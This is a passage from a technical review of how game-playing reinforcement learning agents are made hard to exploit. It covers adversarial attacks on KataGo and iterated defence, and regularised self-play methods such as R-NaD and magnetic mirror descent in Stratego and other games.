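The theorems concern progress towards stronger strategies, which is not what these tests measure. A network can be stronger than nearly everything else and still lose badly to one opponent. This can happen even in the top cluster, because members of the same cluster may beat each other in a cycle, as rock, paper and scissors do. The proofs also assume that training finds a strategy that beats the whole population whenever one exists, but training a real network may fail to find it.

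### More opponents on a fixed budget

Czempin and Gleave gave every additional opponent its own full training run. If total training is fixed instead, a larger population leaves less for each member. According to *DiffFP* (2025), each best response then has to stop early, which leaves the population full of under-trained policies.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) examined this trade-off with simulated robots. Its adversaries disturbed the robot's movements, and all the versions had the same total number of training steps. Three and five adversaries worked well on every robot tested. With a hopping robot, the researchers tried up to eleven adversaries, when their machines ran out of memory, and found signs that too many hurt performance. They couldn't establish whether this was because each adversary got a smaller share of the training. Czempin and Gleave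 suggest another reason the benefits ran out so early: disturbing a robot's movements probably allows fewer strategies than playing a game against it.

*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) found that agents for the card game Big 2 won slightly fewer games when they trained against old versions of themselves. Agents trained only against their current version won 90.1%, 64.8% and 43.5% of games in three tests, while agents trained with the same algorithm against saved versions won 88.7%, 61.6% and 40.6%. The researchers think that old opponents provide less useful practice when training is short, but that their variety might make an agent more robust over a longer run. The tests used fixed opponents, so they don't show whether the agents with the lower win rates were already harder to exploit.

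## Go: nine rounds of attack and defence on KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced an attack on KataGo, which was already far stronger than any person at Go. The adversary trained for the attack won 97% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions (visits) before each move, and 72% when it searched 10 million. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it with stones that join up in a ring. It then slowly encloses the ring from outside, and KataGo doesn't react until the ring is beyond saving. An amateur would see the danger and capture the small group in the middle first. The adversary itself loses to amateurs, according to the paper.

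Tseng and colleagues then tried to remove this weakness through training. Go seemed a favourable setting because people understand the attack well enough to teach a beginner how to stop it, and because playing well in a zero-sum game does not fundamentally conflict with being hard to exploit.

Researchers tested each defence by training new adversaries with the original attack method. The adversary's network has about 1 million parameters, compared with 47 million for the KataGo network it first beat. It plays a frozen copy of the victim and learns only from its own moves. When it searches ahead, it uses the victim's network to predict the victim's replies. The attacker can therefore query the victim without limit but has no access to its weights.

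### Three definitions of robustness

A Go program is *human-robust* if no person of ordinary skill could turn its losses into wins by taking over some of its moves. An all-knowing observer chooses when the person steps in, but the person must find the better move deliberately and without hindsight. Every program that Tseng and colleagues tested fails this standard, because an amateur who took over at the right moment could stop the attacks almost every time.

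*Training-compute robustness* is the least compute needed to train an adversary that wins a chosen share of games. It depends on the attacker's access to the victim, since someone who could copy its weights would win half the games without training.

*Inference-compute robustness* is how quickly the victim's results against an adversary improve as the victim searches more. Tseng and colleagues compared this with how quickly each victim improves against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. An adversary that holds up better than this copy is exploiting a mistake that extra search doesn't readily correct. Some of the adversaries they trained quickly became less effective as the victim searched more, but the strongest ones did better than the copy against every defended program.

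### Seeding self-play with known bad positions

David Wu, KataGo's developer, began his own defence in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from hand-written positions that already contained rings. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found more examples. These shares are small, but Wu estimates in a discussion of *Go has been un-solved* that large, vulnerable rings occur naturally in less than 0.1% of games. Within two months, he saw dramatic changes in how the network judged many such positions.

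The defence worked against the attack it was designed for. By May 2023 KataGo beat the original adversary in 94.1% of games without any search, as the research team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports. But new adversaries kept finding ways to win:

| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's training compute, as a share of KataGo's | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
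| June 2022, before seeding | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
| May 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 13% | 47% |
| December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| December 2023 | Same ring attack | 65,536 | 13% | 27% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring attack | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| May 2024 | Same larger ring attack | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |

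In February 2024 Wu added positions from both December attacks to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 network, the ring attack won 3% of games at 4,096 visits, down from 65%, and the gift attack won 0% at 512 visits, down from 91%. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older adversary for another 293 GPU-days (days of work for one Nvidia V100 chip). It learned to build a bigger, oblong ring and won 75% of games. The extra training was less than 1% of the 41,511 GPU-days that KataGo's own training had taken by then, although the older adversary had already taken 3,378 GPU-days to train.

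The larger-ring attack also beat the December network in 35% of games at 65,536 visits. The adversary trained specifically against that network had won only 27%, so the earlier test had understated the weakness.

In the gift attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo gives up two stones as if it could take one back, but the superko rule, which bans repeating an earlier board position, forbids the recapture. Wu found that the network's raw predictions didn't change when he changed the superko rule. His best guess, in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, is that the network overgeneralised. The same shape is harmless in nearly all ordinary games, because the moves come in a different order and the rule doesn't matter.

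Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the adversaries' games and then tried to repeat their attacks on the December network without a computer's help. He succeeded with the larger ring on his third attempt, when KataGo used 4,096 visits. The other ring attack took him over 20 attempts at 512 visits. He could carry out the gift attack only at a single visit, because with more visits the attack requires very precise control over where KataGo searches. A trained exploiter can therefore find weaknesses that even an expert who knows about them can't easily use.

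### The training loop

Seeding depends on people to collect the bad positions. Tseng and colleagues automated the process by having the victim play directly against adversaries, which requires more games but no knowledge of Go. They started with the June 2022 KataGo network, v₀, and the original adversary, a₀. Each round n, from 1 to 9, had two steps:

1. Freeze the latest adversary, aₙ₋₁. Train the victim further, with 18% of its games against this adversary and 82% in self-play, until its win rate against the adversary levels off. The result is vₙ.
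2. Freeze vₙ. Train the adversary further against it, until the adversary wins most games at a chosen number of visits or the compute budget runs out. The result is aₙ.

The 18% share of games against the adversary came from preliminary experiments. The victim learns from both sides' moves in self-play but only from its own moves against the adversary, so a self-play game supplies twice as much data about which moves to choose. That data is therefore about 90% from self-play and 10% from games against the adversary. The victim often became much weaker at ordinary Go when the self-play portion was 80% or less, and it learned the defence more slowly when the portion was 95% or more.

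Retraining the simulated robot runner against one adversary had made it play worse against a normal opponent. Training on self-play games protected KataGo from the same problem. KataGo also kept training on games from all previous rounds, which helped it retain its ability to beat older adversaries.

Each adversary began against a weakened opponent. In the early rounds this was a partly trained version of the new victim, and in the later ones it was the finished victim with only four visits. Once the adversary won enough games, usually 75%, it moved on to a harder opponent, often the same victim with twice as many visits. This gave the adversary some wins to learn from at every stage, but it also meant that a short training run ended before the adversary had faced a strongly searching victim:

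| Round | Defence, GPU-days | Attack, GPU-days | Most visits the adversary trained against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 | |

### What the final victim could and couldn't beat

The victim quickly learned to beat each adversary in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and the final version, v₉, beat all the adversaries from a₁ to a₈. Its win rate rarely reached 100%, even though these opponents play ordinary Go badly.

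Weak adversaries made the victim look safer than it was in some of the earlier rounds. Those from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against their victims at 16 visits or more, but when Tseng and colleagues trained a₉ for longer, it beat every version of the victim, including those that had seemed hard to attack. They conclude that the earlier adversaries had probably got stuck, and that their victims were no more robust than v₉. AlphaStar's exploiters also became less successful as training went on, but nobody ran a longer attack to find out why.

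Tseng and colleagues also trained two adversaries that had no access to the intermediate victims. One started from an early version of the original attack that had not yet learned to use rings. It discovered a ring attack anyway, and it leaves many of its own stones in atari, where the victim could capture them on the next move. The other started from the finished original attack and stalls by passing on its first few turns.

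| Opponent of v₉ | v₉'s visits | Opponent's training compute, as a share of v₉'s | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final adversary, a₉ | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
| Final adversary, a₉ | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| Atari adversary | 512 | 5% | 81% |
| Atari adversary | 4,096 | 5% | 4% |
| Stalling adversary | 512 | 9% | 91% |
| Stalling adversary | 4,096 | 9% | 5% |
| Original KataGo, v₀ | 4,096 | 77% | 66% |

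KataGo is already superhuman at 512 visits, so the weakness the two new adversaries found is serious. They used 600 visits, slightly more than the victim, but the extra search doesn't explain their success. The atari adversary still won 13% of games with no search, and the stalling adversary did as well with 64 visits as with 600.

Their failure at 4,096 visits may mean that the nine rounds protected the victim when it searches deeply. But the original attack made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search, so either new adversary might have done the same with more training. The success of a₉ at 65,536 visits shows that v₉ still had a weakness at that level of search, although finding it took an adversary that had trained through all nine rounds.

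These win rates give minimum values for exploitability. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, and the players alternate colours, the original KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits was at least 0.94. The most successful known opponent of v₉ at that setting is the original KataGo, which wins 66% of games, giving a minimum of 0.32. At 512 visits, the stalling adversary's results against v₉ give a minimum of 0.82. Known exploitability therefore fell substantially at 4,096 visits but remained large at 512. Because these values are minimums, true exploitability may have fallen less.

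The adversary's 42% win rate at 65,536 visits is below 50%, so it gives no useful minimum. Losing that often is still a striking failure for a superhuman program, because any amateur could stop the trick the adversary relies on.

### What the defence cost

The nine attacks took 18 times as much compute as the nine defences. Training v₉ took 28,296 GPU-days, including KataGo's original training and the training of all the adversaries that v₉ learned from. That is 31% more than the 21,681 GPU-days spent on the original network.

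After nine rounds of defence, the least compute known to produce an attack that wins most games at 4,096 visits had risen about 3.3-fold, from 2,223 to 7,337 GPU-days. This probably overstates the improvement, because the higher figure covers the entire line of adversaries up to a₉, and a more direct route to an equally good attack may exist. At lower search, v₉ was no harder to attack than the original KataGo. The atari adversary was winning over 60% of games against v₉ at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days of training, less than the original adversary needed to learn to beat the original KataGo.

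The defence also weakened the network's ordinary play. The final victim lost 66% of its games to the network it started from, a drop of 107 Elo points, though it remained clearly superhuman. Some of the drop may be unrelated to the adversaries, because Tseng and colleagues simplified KataGo's self-play for these runs. For example, they used only one set of rules and left out handicap games.

### Why the repairs didn't add up

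Each defence took little training because the victim had to learn only one variant of the attack. The variants are nearly the same to a person. The adversary in round two put a very large group inside the ring. In rounds seven and eight, the inner group contained positions where the players could keep recapturing single stones. The adversary a₉ tended to form a small diamond of four stones. The right reply is always to capture the inner group in time, and anyone who knew how to beat one variant could almost certainly beat them all.

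The network seems to learn the variants separately. Wu explains that the number of possible ring fights is enormous, because the ring may be large or small and solidly or loosely connected, and the group inside may be safe, doomed or undecided. Each of these features can change the correct move. Ordinary fights between large groups are just as varied, but self-play produces plenty of them. It produces rings so rarely that the network is left with many separate gaps in its knowledge. An adversary finds one or two of these gaps more or less by chance, then perfects its attack on them, and its training puts little pressure on it to find others.

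This also explains why the attacker has the advantage. The defender has to close every gap because an attacker needs only one, but each round of defence trains the victim only against the gap that the latest adversary found.

The victims' defence partly generalised. A ring adversary trained against the December 2023 KataGo became steadily less effective against successive victims up to v₄, although none of them had trained against it. The last five rounds brought no further improvement against this adversary. a₉ won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 network, which it had not trained against, so KataGo's seeded positions and the automated loop had left some of the same weaknesses.

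Cycling can't explain these results, because v₉ still beat all the adversaries from a₁ to a₈. Its training had missed some opponents, since a₉ and the two new adversaries beat it, but it also generalised poorly from the opponents it had met. After nine different ring adversaries, the network still hadn't learned to handle rings in general, as a person would have. Adding opponents one at a time is a slow way to make such a network robust.

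### Changing the network

Wu had suggested that the network's design made rings hard to learn. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points on the board. The network could count a group's liberties (the empty points next to it) by passing running totals from stone to stone. This works when the group branches like a tree, but in a ring the totals can travel all the way round, so that the network counts the same liberties again. That would make a doomed group look safe. In support of this idea, Wu found that the misjudgement often disappears when he edits a position to break the ring.

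Tseng and colleagues tested this explanation by training a Go program with a vision transformer, which can directly combine information from distant parts of the board. With 32,768 visits it played at about the level of the best humans. The original adversary still won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, and a retrained version won 78% at 65,536 visits.

One test position on an 11×11 board shows the error. Black is winning, but with 512 visits the transformer program gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When the researchers swapped a single stone to break the ring, the estimate for White fell to 1.7%, which was correct.

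The weakness can therefore occur without a convolutional network, though the shortage of rings in self-play could still cause it in both designs. The experiment provides little evidence about whether attacking a transformer takes more compute, because the transformer program had trained for only 563 GPU-days and the adversary that beat it had used 4.7 times as much compute in total.

A later network, described in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* by Ju, Wu and colleagues, alternates convolutional and transformer layers and has done better on recorded attacks. On 24 games by the original adversary, this design cut the estimated probability of a successful attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. The result doesn't show how the network would fare against an adversary trained to beat it, since KataGo's seeded networks also resisted the original adversary and then lost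 to new ones.

KataGo released transformer networks in August 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that they play significantly better and misread complicated fights less often. Nobody appears to have published an attack trained against the networks KataGo released in 2025 or 2026, so their robustness is unknown.

There are signs that the old weakness remains. In August 2026 the former world champion Ke Jie said that people can beat the strongest Go programs, even after giving them a nine-stone head start, by playing in a deliberately foolish way that a weak program had discovered (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). His remark, made in a livestream, is not a test of any particular network, but it contrasts sharply with results from ordinary play. A month earlier Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, had beaten KataGo by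 two games to one after receiving a two-stone head start (강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026).

### One line of adversaries

The nine rounds tested a narrow version of exploiter training. They used one adversary at a time, each continuing from the one before, so the attacks changed gradually and all belonged to the ring family. AlphaStar's league ran several exploiters at once and reset them to encourage variety. PSRO would have trained each new opponent against a mixture of earlier victims. Tseng and colleagues suggest that population methods such as PSRO might automatically find attacks like this one and train the agent to resist them, but nobody appears to have published such a test in Go.

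Restarting adversaries would probably add some variety to the attacks. The gift attack, trained against the December 2023 KataGo, and the atari attack, trained against v₉, began from the same early checkpoint, but only the atari attack uses a ring. Two runs are too few to show how many other kinds of attack exist.

The main obstacle is the compute needed to train each new opponent. An attack in the nine rounds took 568 GPU-days on average, even though each adversary started from one that was already trained. At that rate, training 80 adversaries, the size of the largest population in Laser Tag, would take about 45,000 GPU-days, roughly twice as much as the original KataGo's entire training. Tseng and colleagues therefore put finding attacks with less compute first among their proposals. They also suggest letting the victim keep learning while it is in use, so that an attacker could no longer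 practise against a frozen target.

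## Regularised self-play: lowering exploitability without exploiters

Adding opponents can stop self-play from cycling through the same strategies. So can penalising a single agent, as it plays itself, for moving far from a chosen strategy, called the reference. AlphaStar used such a penalty alongside its exploiters, with the network trained on human games as the reference. In DeepMind's small experiments, the penalty raised the main agent's rating more than both kinds of exploiter combined. Several later systems rely on such penalties, known generally as regularisation, and train no exploiters.

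### How a penalty stops the cycle

In ordinary self-play, the agent tries to maximise its average score against its current opponent. In regularised self-play, it maximises

average score − α × KL(π ‖ ρ), where KL(π ‖ ρ) = Σ π(a) × log(π(a) / ρ(a)), summed over all moves a.

π is the agent's strategy, ρ is the reference strategy, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is zero when the agent plays exactly like the reference and grows as the two strategies become more different.

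Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors the reference plays each move a third of the time, and the opponent plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. Without a penalty, the best reply is to play paper every time, which earns 0.3 a game. With α = 0.5, always playing paper carries a penalty of 0.55, so it is worse than copying the reference. The best reply is then to play paper about 55% of the time, rock 25% and scissors 20%. This milder reaction gives the opponent less to react to, so the swings get smaller.

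Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, built this idea into an update rule called magnetic mirror descent. At each step, the new strategy maximises

average score − α × KL(π ‖ ρ) − (1/η) × KL(π ‖ current strategy).

The last term limits how far the strategy can move in one step, and a larger η allows bigger steps. In a small game the solution has an explicit form:

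new π(a) ∝ [current π(a) × ρ(a)^(αη) × exp(η × score of a)]^(1/(1 + αη)).

If the agent starts with the 50–30–20 mixture and plays a copy of itself with η = 1, its exploitability changes as follows:

| Steps | No penalty (α = 0) | Penalty with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 12 | 0.61 | 0.01 |

Without the penalty, the agent plays mostly paper, then mostly scissors, then returns to 79% rock, ending further from equilibrium than it began. With it, the probability of each move is within one percentage point of a third after 12 steps. The latest version is nearly unexploitable on its own, so a developer can deploy a single network, unlike with fictitious play.

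### Moving the reference

Self-play with the penalty reaches the equilibrium here because the reference is the equilibrium. Suppose instead that scissors earns 2 points for beating paper. The equilibrium is then 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors. With the same even reference and α = 0.5, self-play settles at about 44% rock, 22% paper and 34% scissors, which has an exploitability of 0.12. Sokota and colleagues prove that magnetic mirror descent with a fixed reference approaches such a point exponentially fast if its steps are small enough. To reach the true equilibrium, the developer has to weaken the penalty over time or move the reference.

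Regularised Nash dynamics, or R-NaD, moves the reference. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, used it to train DeepMind's Stratego player, DeepNash. It repeats three steps:

1. Change the game's rewards to include a penalty for departing from the reference.
2. Train in self-play on this modified game until the strategy settles.
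3. Make the settled strategy the new reference.

In the uneven version of rock-paper-scissors, exploitability falls from 0.12 after the first round to 0.07 after the second and 0.02 after the fifth. With exact calculations, the strategies that successive rounds settle on provably approach a Nash equilibrium, even though α stays the same. A larger α makes each round settle faster and more reliably, but the result stays closer to the old reference, so more rounds may be needed.

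The modified reward for playing move a against the opponent's move b is

ordinary reward − α × log(π(a) / ρ(a)) + α × log(π′(b) / ρ′(b)),

where π′ and ρ′ are the opponent's strategy and reference. Each player receives whatever the other pays in penalties, so the game remains zero-sum. DeepNash uses α = 0.2, so a move that the agent plays twice as often as its reference does costs 0.14. DeepNash changed its reference every 10,000 learning steps at first and every 100,000 later. It phased in each new reference over the first half of the period, because a sudden change in rewards could disrupt learning.

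Magnetic mirror descent leaves the rewards unchanged and applies the penalty in the policy update. *NashDreamer* (2026) notes that with a fixed reference policy, the method's exploitability never falls to zero. It also reports no known convergence proof for versions that move the reference or weaken the penalty. In the original tests, both versions nevertheless approached equilibrium. They did about as well as counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), though an improved version, CFR+, did best. The measurements were exact, but the games were tiny, the largest being Leduc poker with 9,300 positions.

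### Two Stratego programs

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. There are over 10^33 possible arrangements, and a player learns what an enemy piece is only when it fights. Good play therefore requires a lot of bluffing and randomness.

DeepNash learned without human games. In April 2022 it won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, an online Stratego site, and reached third place in the site's rankings. Perolat and colleagues describe it as robust against opponents who try to exploit it, but this claim rests on the theory behind R-NaD. They have no measurement of exploitability because, they say, computing a best response in Stratego is intractable.

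The DeepNash team also had some help from a human exploiter. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, looked for weaknesses in successive versions, and the team used what he found to improve the agent. One known weakness was that the network gave every move some probability, so an opponent could shuffle pieces back and forth until DeepNash made a rare blunder. The team therefore trained it further with a rule that removed moves with a probability below 3%.

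Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, argue that the Gravon games were a weak test because most strong players had left the site by then and DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were playing a program whose strategy never changed. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost nine, and it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it faced.

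Their own program, Ataraxos, was the first to play Stratego better than any human. It also learns by regularised self-play without human games. For moves, the reference policy picks a movable piece at random, then a random legal move for it. Training starts with a strong penalty and large steps, then gradually reduces both. When the researchers reduced the penalty too quickly, the program improved fast at first, but its play lost its randomness and often became easy to exploit. The program stayed weak when they reduced the penalty too slowly.

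Ataraxos also searches before each move. It samples likely identities for the hidden pieces, plays out each candidate move with its own network controlling both sides, and then makes one more regularised update for that decision only. Removing this update's penalty for departing from the network's usual play lowers the program's rating from 2,218 to 1,733, well below the 2,095 that the network scores without search. Without the penalty, the search finds moves that work against the quirks of its own network but fail against other opponents.

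Sokota and colleagues tested Ataraxos in 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships. They told him that the program would not adapt to him, gave him time to prepare between games, and paid him extra for wins and draws. Ataraxos won 15, lost one and drew four. ROA-Star, which trained with exploiters, had done no better than 12–8 in its own 20-game series. The two games are too different to compare the results directly, but Niemeijer had a similar opportunity to find a weakness and got much less from it.

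In Barrage Stratego, the smaller version of the game, the network won 50-game series against three of the world's top four players without search. Its closest result was 26 wins, 21 losses and three draws against Niemeijer. With search, the program won a second series against him by 31 to 14 with five draws, although he knew its style and the kinds of setup it used. Pipeline PSRO's population had faced only weak programs in Barrage.

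The cost was also far lower than DeepNash's:

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes for two to three months | 16 H100 GPUs for a week, then 4 for four days |
| Estimated cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | Under $8,000 |
| Self-play games | About 5.5 billion | About 160 million |

DeepNash's figures rely partly on one researcher's memory of the training run. Both programs use regularised self-play, so the saving comes from better training and faster software, and it doesn't measure what a population would have cost. But it shows that a strong program for a game with this much hidden information doesn't need an expensive league.

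The evaluation of Ataraxos relies on people, not trained exploiters, to look for weaknesses. Twenty games are enough to show that a champion couldn't easily beat it, but an exploiter can play millions and might find weaknesses the champion missed. DeepMind told the researchers that DeepNash's code no longer works, so nobody can now train an exploiter against it.

### Exact exploitability in five larger games

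Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic comparison with population methods in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*. They suspected that ordinary policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network directly to make successful moves more likely, were better than their reputation. These methods often include an entropy bonus, which rewards less predictable play and has much the same effect as a penalty for departing from a reference policy that gives every move equal probability.

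To test the idea, the researchers wrote software that computes exact exploitability in under two minutes for five games: Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player, and two versions each of noughts and crosses and 3×3 Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. The games have between 6 million and 27 million information states (situations that a player can tell apart), compared with 936 in Leduc poker, the usual test.

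The study compared seven algorithms. For each algorithm in each game, it tested 50 combinations of settings with three random seeds each, then reran the best five with ten new seeds each. This made 5,250 tuning runs and 1,750 final runs, each 10 million steps long, and took over 345,000 hours of processor time.

| Algorithm | Approach | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent | Policy gradient with an entropy bonus | Lowest overall, with little between them |
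| R-NaD | Self-play with a moving reference | Close to the best in some cases, usually worse |
| Neural fictitious self-play | Fictitious play | Close to the best in some cases, usually worse |
| PSRO | Double oracle | Poor in most games |
| ESCHER | Regret minimisation | Poor in every game |

PSRO did very badly. In the four board games, half of its tuning settings ended with an exploitability of about 0.99 or worse. Exploitability here is averaged over the two players, so 1 means that a best response wins every game. PSRO did find an exact equilibrium in some runs of one version of Hex, where the first player can always win with a fixed plan. The equilibrium there doesn't require the mixing of many policies that makes PSRO slow elsewhere.

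Much of the policy-gradient methods' poor reputation comes from setting the entropy bonus too low. The best values were between 0.05 and 0.2, but the defaults in seven popular software libraries range from 0 to 0.01, so researchers who used them ran self-play with almost no protection against cycling.

A defender of population methods could raise several objections, most of which Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge. They tested only the original PSRO from 2017 and none of its many successors, such as Anytime PSRO. Four of the five games are quite similar. All the methods were probably still improving after 10 million steps, and PSRO has to divide that total among many best responses. Giving each response up to 160,000 games instead of 8,000 made the results worse, perhaps because it allowed fewer rounds.

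The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of using a population. PSRO learned its responses with DQN, an older method that estimates the value of each move, rather than PPO. The policy-gradient methods started from an entropy bonus that earlier work had found effective, while PSRO started from standard settings. Rudolph and colleagues say they haven't proved their hypothesis. Their results are strong evidence against using the original PSRO with a small budget, but much weaker evidence against populations in general.

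They also ran fictitious play with exact best responses for 512 rounds. In three of the four board games, it was still at least 60 times as exploitable as CFR+ after the same number of rounds, which suggests that inaccurate learning is not the only problem.

### Attacking agents with different references

Savcı (2026), in *GARIP*, compared three references for regularising self-play, namely a fixed reference, R-NaD's periodic snapshots and GARIP's running average of the agent's own past. In a random game with ten moves per player, exact exploitability (summed over both players) after 5,000 steps was 0.003 with the running average, 0.09 with snapshots, 0.12 with the fixed reference and 2.5 with plain self-play.

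For larger games, Savcı froze each agent and trained a new opponent against it. These are the new opponents' win rates in four board games, averaged over eight runs:

| Game | Running average | Snapshots | Fixed reference | Plain self-play | Fictitious self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 43% | 44% | 76% | 79% | 86% |
| Othello | 55% | 67% | 92% | 94% | 86% |
| Animal Shogi | 43% | 52% | 87% | 25% | 58% |
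| Hex (11×11) | 92% | 89% | 96% | 93% | 96% |

Moving references clearly helped in Connect Four and Othello, and they also helped in the Coin Game, where two players compete to collect coins on a grid. But in Animal Shogi, a small relative of Japanese chess, plain self-play was the hardest to exploit. It also beat the running-average agent in 59% of games and the snapshot agent in 67%. Savcı argues that self-play doesn't cycle in this game, so the penalty only holds the agent back. The training record supports this, since the new opponent's win rate against plain self-play fell from 52% to 28% during training but stayed around 80% or higher in Connect Four. In Hex, no method learned to play well enough for the comparison to mean much.

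The attacks ran for only 400 updates, compared with 1,000 for the agents in the first three games. As in Go, a win rate below 50% gives no useful bound on exploitability. The figures are better for ranking the methods than for judging how safe any of them is.

The fixed reference did badly here, even though methods with a similar penalty did best in Rudolph and colleagues' study. The type of game probably explains part of the difference. Some randomness is useful in games with hidden moves, but Connect Four, Othello and Animal Shogi have no hidden information, so good play doesn't require randomness and a constant pull towards random moves mostly causes mistakes.

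A moving reference can also fail if it falls too far behind the agent. A snapshot replaced every 200 steps is about 100 steps old on average but nearly 200 just before it is replaced, while a running average can stay about 100 steps behind. With these settings in the Coin Game, new opponents came out ahead in 10 of 40 runs with snapshots and in none with the running average. Across all the settings Savcı tested, though, the two methods failed at similar rates, and they performed about equally well when tuned. Savcı didn't test DeepNash's full schedule for changing its reference.

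Straka and colleagues trained their Generals.io agent with plain self-play. They found that a running average of the network's weights consistently played better than the latest version, so they deployed the average.

### Opponents that training never reaches

Regularisation directly addresses cycling, but it isn't clear whether it helps against opponents that self-play never produces. A pull towards random moves makes the agent try more things. But if a plan needs 20 unusual moves in a row and the agent plays each with 5% probability, the plan will appear about once in 10^26 games. An exploiter can find such a plan in stages, because it earns a reward for each improvement against one fixed target.

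The choice of reference matters here too. AlphaStar's reference included human strategies that random play would almost never find. DeepNash and Ataraxos had no source of human strategies, and R-NaD's reference is based on what the agent has already learned. If the agent has stopped trying a style of play, the next reference will barely include it.

This makes the exact results less reassuring. Rudolph and colleagues could measure exploitability because their boards have only nine spaces and their dice games are short. In games that small, even fairly random play regularly reaches unusual positions, so opponents missing from training matter less than they would in Stratego or StarCraft. Cycling was also not the main weakness of the final KataGo network, so a penalty that only prevented cycling would probably not have taught it to handle rings.

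The argument that a population is unnecessary is therefore strongest for cycling in games with hidden information and for overall playing strength. Someone still has to look for rare, complicated weaknesses. With Ataraxos that would be fairly cheap, since training an exploiter for as long as the program itself trained would cost less than $8,000.
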